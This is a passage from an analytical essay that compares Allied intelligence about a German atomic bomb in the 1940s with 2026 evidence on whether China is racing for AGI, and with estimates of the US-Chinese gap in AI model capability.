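| 0 | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| 1 | 17% | 65% | 17% |
| 2 | 4% | 29% | 11% |
| 3 | 1% | 8% | 11% |

With that small chance of perfect concealment, the third search hardly helps, and more searches like it would not help much either. An official who wanted to get below 10% would need evidence that concealment could not have affected.

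The Allies had some independent evidence. A ban on radio could explain the lack of radio traffic, but not why so many German physicists were still teaching their normal courses. The reports from human sources were less independent, because Rosbaud and the visitors to the Norwegian plant were all in contact with the same few physicists. If the army had run a separate project without those physicists, all of these sources might have missed it.

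American analysts made the problem worse by how they interpreted their evidence. Houghton describes how they took the lack of news about uranium, when so much was leaking out about German rockets, as a sign of exceptional secrecy. They took the open publication of nuclear research as a trick. But if the German journals had suddenly stopped printing such work, the Americans would have had good reason to suspect a bomb project, since their own government was censoring the same subjects. Publication should therefore have lowered their suspicion at least a little. The rockets were also a poor comparison, because the Germans had to test them in flight, where people could see them. A bomb project needed no test flights, though as far as anyone knew it did need enormous factories.

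### Groves's standard and what can be said for it

According to Groves's later account, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, the Americans had to assume, "unless and until we had positive knowledge to the contrary", that Germany's best scientists were working on a bomb with the full support of government and industry. As a belief, this worst-case assumption would mean starting at a probability of 100%, and by the formula above no evidence could then change it.

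The letter to Dill shows that Groves did not believe this. He accepted that a German bomb was unlikely but refused to act on that judgment. He wanted the probability to be low enough to ignore, but he never said how low that was. In the independent case, an official would need three empty searches to get the probability below 1% and five to get it below 0.1%. Nobody could get it to zero by looking from outside, so Groves's doubts lasted until the spring of 1945.

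The two facts Groves wanted explained away were also weak evidence. Germany had seized the Belgian ore by conquering Belgium, and would have held it with or without a bomb project. Its scientists' early interest was unsurprising, since fission had been discovered in Germany. Both facts were about as likely either way, so they should barely have changed anyone's estimate, and explaining them would not have changed it much either. Groves could more usefully have named something that a crash program must have and a research project would lack, such as a separation plant, and asked how likely the Allies were to have missed it.

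Still, he had reasons for caution that the simple example leaves out. One was that the Germans might have found an easier way. Oppenheimer told Groves's intelligence chief, Robert Furman, that separating uranium was such a new science that someone might work out how to do it "in his kitchen sink". Groves feared that Germany could make plutonium quickly by ignoring safety and forcing Jewish prisoners to work in heavy radiation. If there was such a shortcut, the missing factories were much weaker evidence than the British thought. Houghton notes that Groves and his officers were consciously trying to avoid mirror-imaging, the assumption that the Germans would do as the Americans did. That assumption had made the danger look greater in 1942, and avoiding it now had the same effect. By 1944, though, the Americans knew from their own plants how much industry a bomb took, and Wellerstein, looking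 back, remarks that one had to start imagining the Germans "capable of performing miracles".

Groves also had evidence from Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who had been Heisenberg's mentor. Bohr reached the United States in December 1943 and told Furman about Heisenberg's visit to him in occupied Copenhagen in September 1941. Historians do not have a full record of what he told Furman. But in an unsent letter to Heisenberg after the war, Bohr recalled a firm impression that Germany was doing everything it could to develop atomic weapons under Heisenberg's leadership. Coming from a man who knew Heisenberg so well, this would have carried great weight when Groves wrote to Dill a few weeks later. But it was more than two years old and predated Army Ordnance's decision.

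The best argument for Groves comes from the American misjudgment of the Soviet program after the war. American experts agreed that the Soviet Union could not have a bomb before 1953, and it tested one in August 1949. Groves had thought Soviet industry would need twenty years. The United States had broken up his intelligence organization by then, so analysts could infer very little from the scarcity of reports on Soviet work. They based their estimate on what they knew of the American and German projects, much as Compton had done in 1942, but this time the date was about four years too late.

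## Checking whether China is racing for AGI

Good Chinese models are evidence of skill, but they aren't evidence that Beijing has ordered developers to pursue AGI above all else. Judging China's aims and effort requires separate evidence, and the most useful is whatever would look different if China had a crash program.

Public information as of December 2026 suggests that China has something close to a crash program for computer chips and a huge campaign to spread AI through its economy. Several Chinese companies want to build AGI, but there is no public sign of a state crash program to build it first.

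Part of the dispute is about words. Some writers who ask whether China is racing have in mind a state program like the wartime American one. Others mean that Chinese companies are trying to build AGI with government help, which would describe the American side fairly well too. The German precedent bears mainly on the state program, and an analyst could write down in advance how one should differ from ordinary competition:

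| Evidence | With a crash program | With ordinary competition |
|---|---|---|
| State plans | A goal, a deadline and an agency in charge, or total silence | General support for research and industry |
| Public money | Tens of billions of dollars a year for one aim | Subsidies for many technologies |
| Computing power | One or a few teams get the best chips | Companies buy and rent what they can |
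| Companies | The state directs them and imposes secrecy | They publish, compete and look for customers |
| Foreign chips | The best ones, from any source, at once | A trade-off against cost and independence |

### What the state plans promise

A country's public plans are weak evidence about whether it has a secret program, since Roosevelt did not announce the Manhattan Project. Chinese plans are better evidence than most countries' plans, because Beijing uses them to tell local governments and companies what it will reward. If Beijing wanted private firms to put AGI ahead of all their other work, it would have to signal that somehow.

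The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (2025) makes the fullest case for the claim in its title. Its account starts with the New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017, in which the State Council, China's cabinet, included mathematical models and theory for general AI among its research subjects. In 2020 the Beijing city government and the Ministry of Science and Technology backed the new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). Inner Mongolia and Anhui later held AGI competitions, and Anhui offered some winners subsidies worth millions of dollars.

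These programs are real, but they are less specific to AGI than their names suggest. The official Chinese term translates more literally as "general-purpose AI". Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, writes in his newsletter High Capacity that Beijing's municipal measures for AGI hardly differ from its measures for AI in general. Both support computing, data and applications. A provincial contest for useful software is about as likely with a national crash program as without one, so it is little evidence either way.

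The AI+ Initiative, which the State Council set out in August 2025, has produced the same disagreement. It aims to integrate AI across 90% of the economy by 2030, according to *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026). Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) points out that the text never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The Jamestown Foundation nevertheless concludes that the initiative made "applied AGI" a national benchmark, because it calls for AI agents throughout industry and government. This uses the term too loosely, since agents well short of AGI can run a warehouse, and China could reach 90% adoption without building AGI.

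In March 2026 the National People's Congress approved the *15th Five-Year Plan*, which covers 2026 to 2030. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments, Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one. AGI gets part of one sentence, which encourages work on agents, robots and swarms and then adds "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The plan also lists a brain-inspired general intelligence system among its brain-research projects. In the same collection, Johanna Costigan notes that the government's 2026 work report doesn't mention AGI. She infers that officials see it as a longer-term goal, suited to a five-year plan but not pressing enough for a one-year plan.

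The planners write more urgently about chips. They promise "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in integrated circuits, machine tools, basic software and a few other fields, but AI is not among them. It appears in the next section, with quantum technology, biotechnology and new energy, where the language is calmer. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) blurs this distinction by applying "extraordinary measures", probably a translation of the same phrase, to AI and quantum technology. A reader who saw only that report would think Beijing had announced an emergency effort on AI.

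Xi Jinping's statements are harder to interpret. In April 2025 he told the Politburo, the party's top leadership, to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. The Jamestown Foundation takes this as a tacit endorsement of AGI. About two weeks later, *China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart, 2025) described China as putting adoption ahead of AGI. It quotes an audience member at a Washington event, who said Xi would find even a tenuous American lead "nearly intolerable" if he believed what American labs say about AI, and asked why the lead had not done more damage to relations. The simplest answer is that Xi did not believe the labs, or did not yet, but this is still a guess based on what he has not done.

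### Where the money and the computers go

In its peak year, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American GDP. The same share of China's economy, which is worth roughly $20 trillion a year, would be about $80 billion a year. Nobody has found China spending that much public money on AGI. In a 2025 article for The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke found no signs of a major investment in a Manhattan-type project for AGI.

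Beijing does spend heavily on technology. Chan told a House committee in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026) that it has a new $138 billion venture capital fund. One of the fund's main targets is embodied AI (robots and other machines controlled by AI). But $138 billion is the fund's total size, not a yearly budget, and the fund also covers other technologies.

Smaller subsidies give a better idea of what officials want to buy. In the DigiChina forum, Charles Sun describes a proposal to give domestic products a 20% advantage in government purchasing. He also cites reports that energy subsidies have cut power costs by up to half for some data centers that use Chinese-made AI chips. These data centers receive the subsidy for using Chinese chips, whether they are training a frontier model or running a bank's chatbot.

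Private spending on AI is much larger in the United States than in China. Alibaba, one of the biggest investors in China, plans to put more than $53 billion into AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, about nine times as much per company on average. Zhipu, a Beijing lab also known as Z.ai, had raised about $2 billion by the spring of 2026, according to Transformer, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

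Chan thinks Chinese firms are both unwilling and unable to spend more. American export controls keep the best chips from them, investors offer them less money, and Beijing has other priorities. Low German spending reflected a lasting decision, but if Chinese spending is low mainly for lack of chips, it could jump as soon as the supply improves.

How China distributes its chips can help separate these explanations. A government that badly wanted AGI and had too few good chips would gather them for its best team. (The DX rating that the American commission proposed for its own project would do something similar.) China has not done this. Transformer reports no concerted move by the government to centralize computing power. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) names more than a dozen Chinese companies with their own model families, including the food-delivery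 company Meituan, and describes them as competing as ferociously with one another as with foreign rivals. Scarcity cannot explain spreading chips over so many teams, because doing so slows down the best of them. This dispersal is probably the strongest public evidence against a state crash program.

The Five-Year Plan does call for national monitoring and scheduling of computing power. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains in the DigiChina forum that the aim is to send work to underused data centers, many of which local governments built without much regard to demand. This would use existing computing power more efficiently, but scattered data centers cannot easily train a frontier model, which takes a great many advanced chips working closely together.

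However, the planners also want feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale intelligent computing clusters", which could train one. A feasibility study doesn't commit anyone to building anything, though, as the German report of February 1942 shows.

### What the companies are trying to build

Chinese founders are often open about wanting AGI. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has said it is his goal. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. The LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs's overall impression is that Chinese companies have started to take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence,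 which would make Wu an exception.

Such statements attract staff and investors in any country, so they are about equally likely whether or not China has a state program. But they do show that China has people who might persuade the state to start one, as Szilard tried to do in America. Liang, for example, met Xi in 2025.

What the companies do with their work is better evidence, because a crash program would almost certainly restrict it. In 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that anyone can download. Chen and Gu (2026), in *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, an article in the state-run Global Times, celebrated the release as a contribution to the world. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see nothing yet like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. The planners also want to give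 leading companies more freedom to choose their own technical routes, which would be unusual for a crash program. However, open releases don't show what the companies may be keeping private.

Several Chinese labs are also catching up by following the leading labs. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026) notes accusations that Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai have engaged in large-scale distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Distillation on that scale would show a strong wish to keep up, but a lab that relied on it would need another lab to stay ahead. Chan adds that distillation explains only part of Chinese progress, since the same labs publish innovations of their own.

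American analysts might also look for the wrong kind of program. In the United States, most money for AGI goes into ever larger language models. Zhu Songchun, who runs BIGAI, doubts that this will work and thinks AGI must be able to act in the physical world. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang et al., 2025) argues that China supports robots and drones both for commercial reasons and as a path to AGI. If this is right, some of the money for robots is also money for AGI, and anyone who counts only data centers will miss it. Groves had a similar worry about a German shortcut to the bomb.

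But China would want robots anyway. Its population has shrunk for four years in a row, and it has nearly as many people over 60 as the United States has people.

### Chips as a limit and as a sign of intent

Chan denies that Chinese policymakers are aiming for AGI, but he calls their effort to make chips in China "Manhattan Project-like". He lists signs of this effort that are missing for AGI. The government supports companies that make chipmaking equipment, and Huawei coordinates a network of factories and suppliers. The factories aim to raise their output of advanced chips from 20,000 to 100,000 wafers a year within one to two years. Chinese companies supplied nearly 41% of China's AI chips in 2025. Before 2023, Nvidia held 90% or more of that market. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the extreme ultraviolet machine that prints the finest circuits, though commercial use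 is probably years away.

Like a reactor in wartime Germany, a chip industry could be the first half of a larger program. But chips also go into phones, cars and weapons, and China has an obvious reason to make its own because the United States cut it off from the best AI chips and chipmaking tools in 2022 and 2023. Chan credits those controls, along with earlier ones against Huawei, with sharply accelerating the Chinese effort. Almost any government would have reacted that way, whatever it thought of AGI, so the chip program is weak evidence of China's present aims. The program would still save Beijing years if it later decided to race for AGI.

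Beijing's attitude to foreign chips is more revealing. The commission's *China Bulletin* reports that Chinese leaders are pressing AI labs to use domestic hardware, and Chan expects Chinese chips to remain well behind Nvidia's best, chip for chip. A government that thought AGI was a few years away and wanted it first would let its labs use the best chips they could get. Beijing seems willing to accept slower progress in return for independence, though a government preparing for a very long race might make the same choice. Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model, released in June 2026, entirely on Chinese chips, so training a model without foreign chips is already possible.

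American chip policy is also evidence of whether Washington believes it is in a race, since a government that believed this would be reluctant to sell its rival key inputs, just as Groves would not have sold uranium to Germany. Rendall and colleagues point out that the US government has repeatedly loosened its controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, and conclude that it has not consistently behaved as if it were racing.

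David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, supported the sales because he thought it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own. This reasoning makes sense if the contest is over market share, but very little sense if the first country to reach AGI wins everything.

The remaining export controls still hold Chinese labs back. Chan told the House committee that a lack of computing power constrains them, startups most of all. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) lists export controls among the pressures that could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

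If Beijing has spare chips, it has not used them to end this shortage. It could be saving them for a secret team, but letting some of its best labs fall behind would be a strange risk for a government racing to build AGI.

### Signs of a change in 2026

Most published assessments agree that China has no crash program for AGI, but they are less independent than they look. Transformer's article is based largely on a paper its author co-wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and it quotes Chan. Rendall and colleagues also cite Ó hÉigeartaigh when they conclude that China is not obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, "at any rate in public". The Allies had the same problem because their informants all knew the same few physicists.

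The article also quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who has followed Chinese AI policy for years. He says the party asks what any technology can do for the party's economic, political and social goals five years from now, and that it thought about AI the same way six years ago.

Agreement from more hawkish analysts is stronger evidence. In March 2026, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which had called for an American Manhattan Project, published *Two Loops*, a paper by its own researchers. *Two Loops* describes a Chinese strategy of open models and industrial data, and warns that China could gain an advantage this way even if controls on training chips succeed. This is a serious competitive threat that does not depend on AGI.

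*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, takes the threat seriously enough to recommend that the United States prepare to steal AGI technology if China gets it first. It still concludes that AGI is not the "North Star" in China that it is in Silicon Valley. It adds "at least not yet" because AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities.

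Other signs point the same way. Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era* (Ma, 2026) interprets Xi's attendance at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 as a sign of a push to make AI a pillar of China's geopolitical strategy. In November, an article in the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative publication. The article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view.

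A government that takes superintelligence seriously may decide to race for it or to hold back. Army Ordnance and Roosevelt both knew how powerful an atomic bomb might be, but only Roosevelt raced to build one. The *Qiushi* article therefore makes a future Chinese program somewhat more likely, but it is only weak evidence that one exists now. As of December 2026, a Chinese state crash program for AGI still looks unlikely, though less clearly so than when Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote in September 2025.

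### What would change the verdict

CNAS recommends that the US government track the inputs to AGI as well as the performance of the best models. Some findings would count for much more than others:

- **The state hands the scarcest chips to one or two teams.** This would be the most important change, because ordinary industrial policy gives Beijing little reason to do it.
- **An ultra-large cluster goes from feasibility study to construction, with a state laboratory as its main user.** A cluster that rented its capacity to many companies would mean much less.
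- **Several leading labs stop publishing at about the same time, or their best-known researchers drop out of sight.** Belfield suggested watching for this, and Peierls did something like it with German lecture lists. One company closing its models to make money would not count.
- **Beijing lets a few chosen labs ignore the pressure to use Chinese chips.** That would suggest it had begun to value speed over independence.
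- **The yearly work report or the budget sets a date for AGI.** Words alone would be weak evidence, but money attached to a deadline would not.

This list omits a Chinese model that matches the best American one because such a model would be evidence of skill, and companies could build it without any order from the state. The shortage of advanced chips offers an earlier test. If a leading lab such as Moonshot runs short of computing power and Beijing quickly gets it more by diverting it from other companies, the case that China is running a crash program will be much stronger. If Beijing lets the lab slow down, it will be hard to argue that China treats reaching AGI first as a national emergency.

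## Measuring the lead between American and Chinese models

A capability lead is how far one side's best models are ahead, usually given as the number of months the other side takes to match them. Most careful estimates from 2026 put the American lead over China at four to eight months. Headline figures ranged from no lead to nine months. Much of the disagreement comes from the different ways people turn test scores into a single number.

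### From test scores to months

Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Each benchmark covers only one kind of work, so analysts combine many of them into an overall score. To measure the lead, they find the first American model that scored as well as a given Chinese model and count the months between the two releases.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, measures the lead of American models over Chinese ones with its Epoch Capabilities Index. From 2023 to the end of 2025, an American model was always at the top of the index, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. For example, Kimi K2 Thinking, released by the Beijing company Moonshot in November 2025, scored about 145. That was slightly below the score of about 147 for OpenAI's o3, which came out almost seven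 months earlier, in April.

These scores are uncertain. Epoch AI's error range for Kimi K2 Thinking runs from about 143 to 147. Epoch reports that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so this four-point range represents more than three months of progress.

The US government's testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses an approach inspired by item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. A student who answers hard questions should get more credit than one who answers the same number of easy ones, but nobody knows in advance exactly how hard each question is. The method therefore estimates the students' abilities and the questions' difficulties together, from the full record of who got what right. CAISI treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. Its formula is

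chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI measures a model's ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply its odds of success on a task by ten. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time.

In May 2026 CAISI (2026) published results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested. V4 Pro scored 800, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. CAISI put the lag at about eight months because V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out that much earlier.

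### The estimates from 2026

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reported a shorter lag that July, finding that the model, released in June, matched GPT-5.2 from the previous December. The assessment left out abstract reasoning, one of DeepSeek's weakest areas, so the shorter lag doesn't show that China gained two months between May and July. On hacking alone, GLM-5.2 matched an American model only four months older. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, separately estimated the gap in hacking and found that it had narrowed since 2025.

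The boldest claims followed Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 on 16 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the best public American models in a test of building web pages. Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, cited analysts who thought it could cut the gap to "weeks". But even on the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12, as scaling01 (2026) noted in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

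A week after the release, UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported a much larger gap in hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. The testers had run only a few evaluations, and K3's overall hacking score came from a single benchmark. The blogger thezvi looked at K3's abilities more broadly in *On Kimi K3* and guessed that it was about six months behind.

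Other estimates compare open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. Epoch AI made one in May 2026, and in September Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported a similar figure from Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has called its report partly advocacy. These figures are often applied to China because Chinese companies make many of the best open models. If a Chinese company had a closed model better than the best open ones, China's lag would be shorter than the open-model lag.

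Percentages on public leaderboards make the gap look smaller still. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9% in May and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Its estimate had fallen to about 3% by October, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The same article cites Stanford's AI Index, which put the gap at 2.7% in March. Bloomberg's figures show the American lead shrinking from May to October, but combining them with Stanford's would make it seem to have tripled between March and May.

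| Date | Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2025 | Epoch AI | Chinese and American models | 7 months on average (range 4–14) |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models | 4 months on average |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models | About 6 months (4 for hacking) |
| Mid-2026 | AISI | Open and closed models, hacking only | 4–7 months |
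| July 2026 | thezvi | Kimi K3 and the best closed models | At least 4 months, probably 6 |
| September 2026 | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Open and closed models | 4.4 months |
| October 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence, in China Daily | Chinese and American models | About 3% |
| November 2026 | Ahmed | Chinese models and their competitors | Up to 9 months (forecast) |

The latest measurements are from September and October. The newer November figure is a forecast of what could happen as American restrictions tighten.

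### How four percent can also be eight months

CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 could support a headline about a small gap or a large one. On six public tests of software engineering, science and mathematics, V4 Pro averaged 88% and GPT-5.5 averaged 92%. On those tests alone, the gap is about four percentage points, but CAISI put V4 Pro eight months behind.

This is in large part because the six tests were too easy to separate the models. V4 Pro scored 90% or more on four of them, so no rival could have beaten it by more than ten percentage points on those. The overall gap of 460 points on CAISI's scale means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task. The next table uses the formula to show how that difference in ability would look on tests of varying difficulty.

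| Weaker model's score | Stronger model's score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 99.8% | 3 |
| 90% | 99% | 9 |
| 50% | 93% | 43 |
| 10% | 61% | 51 |

The gap was large on harder tests. V4 Pro scored 46% against GPT-5.5's 79% on abstract reasoning puzzles, and 32% against 71% on hacking challenges.

The real scores don't follow the formula exactly. On a science test where V4 Pro scored 74%, GPT-5.5 should have scored about 98%, but it scored only 79%. The formula gives each model a single ability level, but V4 Pro was close behind in science and mathematics and far behind in hacking. CAISI gives five subject areas equal weight, and it tested V4 Pro on only one benchmark in hacking and one in abstract reasoning. Someone who cared mainly about science could reasonably estimate a shorter lag.

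Small percentage gaps also depend on details of the test. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai when it gave GLM-5.2 mathematics problems, and without that prompt the model's scores were 5–10% lower. That drop is larger than the gap Bloomberg Intelligence reported in October.

The lead in months also depends on how scores are converted. Epoch found that open models were four months behind, or eight points on its index. But the best models gain 14 points a year, so eight points takes them about seven months. A four-month lag and an eight-point gap can both be right because progress comes in jumps. Suppose a closed model scores 150 in January, well above any earlier one, and an open model scores 142 in May. The open model is four months behind the first closed model to reach its level, but eight points behind the best.

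The lag in months can also shrink while the difference in what the models can do stays the same or even grows, if progress speeds up. thezvi thought that K3 had cut the lag but that "the months are denser now", meaning that more progress fits into each one.

### The dispute over private tests

DeepSeek's own results had put V4 Pro about level with American models only two months old. CAISI measured a much longer lag, partly because it included tests whose questions are not public. In one of them, PortBench, which CAISI built and hasn't released, a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language.

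The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. CAISI's chart shows China falling further behind, while an index from the independent firm Artificial Analysis shows a roughly constant gap. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also writes the export controls on chips. Outsiders cannot rerun a private test or check it for tasks that happen to favor American models.

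The argument for private tests is that public ones become less reliable over time. Their questions and answers circulate online and end up in training data, so a model may repeat a memorized answer to a question it could not have solved. Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests and publish only the flattering results. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the scores. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published result on one science test to check that it was running the model properly.

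A poor score on PortBench, a private test, is weak evidence that a Chinese lab trained on the public questions, because PortBench may simply require different skills. GLM-5.2 was six points behind GPT-5.5 on a public software test and 36 points behind on PortBench. PortBench's greater difficulty doesn't explain a gap this large, since GPT-5.5's odds of success were about 1.4 times GLM's on the public test and five times GLM's on PortBench. But Anthropic's Opus 4.8 also scored 17 points below GPT-5.5 on PortBench, although it did better than GPT-5.5 on the public test.

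The evidence for an American lead extends beyond PortBench. DeepSeek's model also did badly on the abstract reasoning puzzles from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation and on hacking challenges from a public collection. Britain's institute also found a lag of several months in hacking. Yu Xiaohui, who used to run a Chinese government research academy, told China Daily that Chinese models were broadly comparable in basic abilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and the use of tools. He had no obvious reason to exaggerate the American lead, and his description fits CAISI's results fairly well. CAISI's estimate of eight months may overstate the lag for some kinds of work, but anyone claiming that China has caught up would have to account for all of this evidence.

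### How much of China's progress is copied

A lead also depends on how the follower keeps up. One method is distillation, in which developers question a strong "teacher" model and train a "student" model on the useful answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes an early case. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, used another OpenAI model to translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They then trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models further on these examples.

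Distillation, or training a "student" model on another model's answers, appeals to companies that are short of chips because they can reuse answers that took a lot of computing power to produce. It isn't illegal in itself, and developers elsewhere do it too, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competitors. Distillation can't copy everything a leading model can do, and the student still needs a lot of computing power.

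An American official told Reuters that the US government considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer, since the official's supports tighter controls and the other gives Chinese engineers more credit.

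The best test would be to see what happens when Chinese developers can no longer train on American models' answers, and American companies have begun to run something like it. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) quotes an unnamed source who attributes the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. That suggests Z.ai depended on American models to some degree. In the same week, though, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it says can match models about three to four times its size because of a new design. If that is true, Z.ai can also make progress through its own engineering.

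A second restriction now makes the test harder to interpret. On 19 November a new American rule limited Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centers. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. Even if each new model were as close to the American frontier at release as before, the longer wait would add about three months to Moonshot's average lag, turning a lag of six months into nine. If Chinese models do fall behind in 2027, it will be difficult to separate the effect of losing chips from that of losing answers.

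A company that only distilled could not take the lead. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. Distillation might also produce models with uneven abilities. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that it may explain K3's weakness in hacking. One plausible reason is that American companies block many requests for help with hacking, which leaves fewer answers to copy.

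A Chinese lab can distill American models to catch up and then do its own research, so distillation doesn't rule out overtaking American labs. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, says China still needs more breakthroughs of its own. The more Chinese labs rely on distillation, as Washington says they do, the less an American sprint would achieve on its own, because Chinese labs could use each stronger model that American companies released to improve theirs.

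### A lead that nobody could measure in 1942

The Allies had no German bomb or reactor to test, so they could only guess at the lead. In December 1942, Vannevar Bush guessed that Germany was possibly six months or a year ahead. That gap is about as large as current estimates of the American lead in AI, but the United States was actually ahead. Fermi's reactor started working that same month, and Heisenberg's still didn't work 28 months later.

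Better measurements would not necessarily have helped, because one measurement of a rival's skill is a poor guide to where that rival will be in two years. A benchmark for reactor physics in the first half of 1942 would have accurately shown a near tie, but not that Germany had already decided against building the factories.

The evidence on China covers a much longer period. Chinese companies have usually stayed within a year of the American frontier since 2023, which required continued investment. These comparisons cover only models that companies have released or let others test, but they are enough to show that American AI companies have real competitors, whatever Beijing intends. Groves could have stopped work for two years without Germany catching up, but if American companies released nothing new for a year, Chinese companies would probably match their current public models, unless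 the new restrictions slowed them considerably.

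## What a rival AI program could still hide

Outsiders can learn more about Chinese AI from released models than the Allies ever knew about the German uranium work. But an AI project, unlike a bomb project, does not need factories that are good for little else.

| What to look for | German bomb, 1942–45 | Chinese AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | Some papers and lecture lists, which reached London late | Papers and open-weight models, when companies choose to release them |
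| Products | None | Models that anyone can test |
| People | A few dozen known physicists | A much larger workforce, mostly unknown abroad |
| Materials | Uranium ore and heavy water, from a few known places | Advanced chips, which have many other uses |
| Plants | Separation plants and large reactors | Data centers, which have many other uses |
| Final test | An explosion | A computer run inside a building |

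An AI program's publications and products reveal more than a bomb program's did, but its materials, plants and tests reveal less. A photograph of a German plant like Oak Ridge would have been strong evidence of a bomb project, but a photograph of a data center can't show whether its computers are training a frontier model or streaming video. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles.

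Algorithms are the hardest part of a rival AI program to detect. A team that found a way to train models with much less computing power could keep it in a few files, and outsiders might learn of it only when the team released a model better than its computing power could explain. Frisch and Peierls also fitted the key ideas for the bomb into a short memorandum, but building the bomb still required an enormous plant. An AI team with a new algorithm needs only computers, which it may already have.

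### Models that companies have not released

Tests of public models show what a company could do some time ago. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would soon release its Astra model broadly but would at first give only trusted testers access to its strongest hacking abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), the company had concluded that the model reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity. Three months later, in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. An analyst in Beijing who tested only public American models could not have measured what the unreleased ones could do.

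American analysts have the same problem with Chinese companies. The effect on the lead is simple to work out:

real lead = lead between releases + months the leader held its model back − months the follower held its model back

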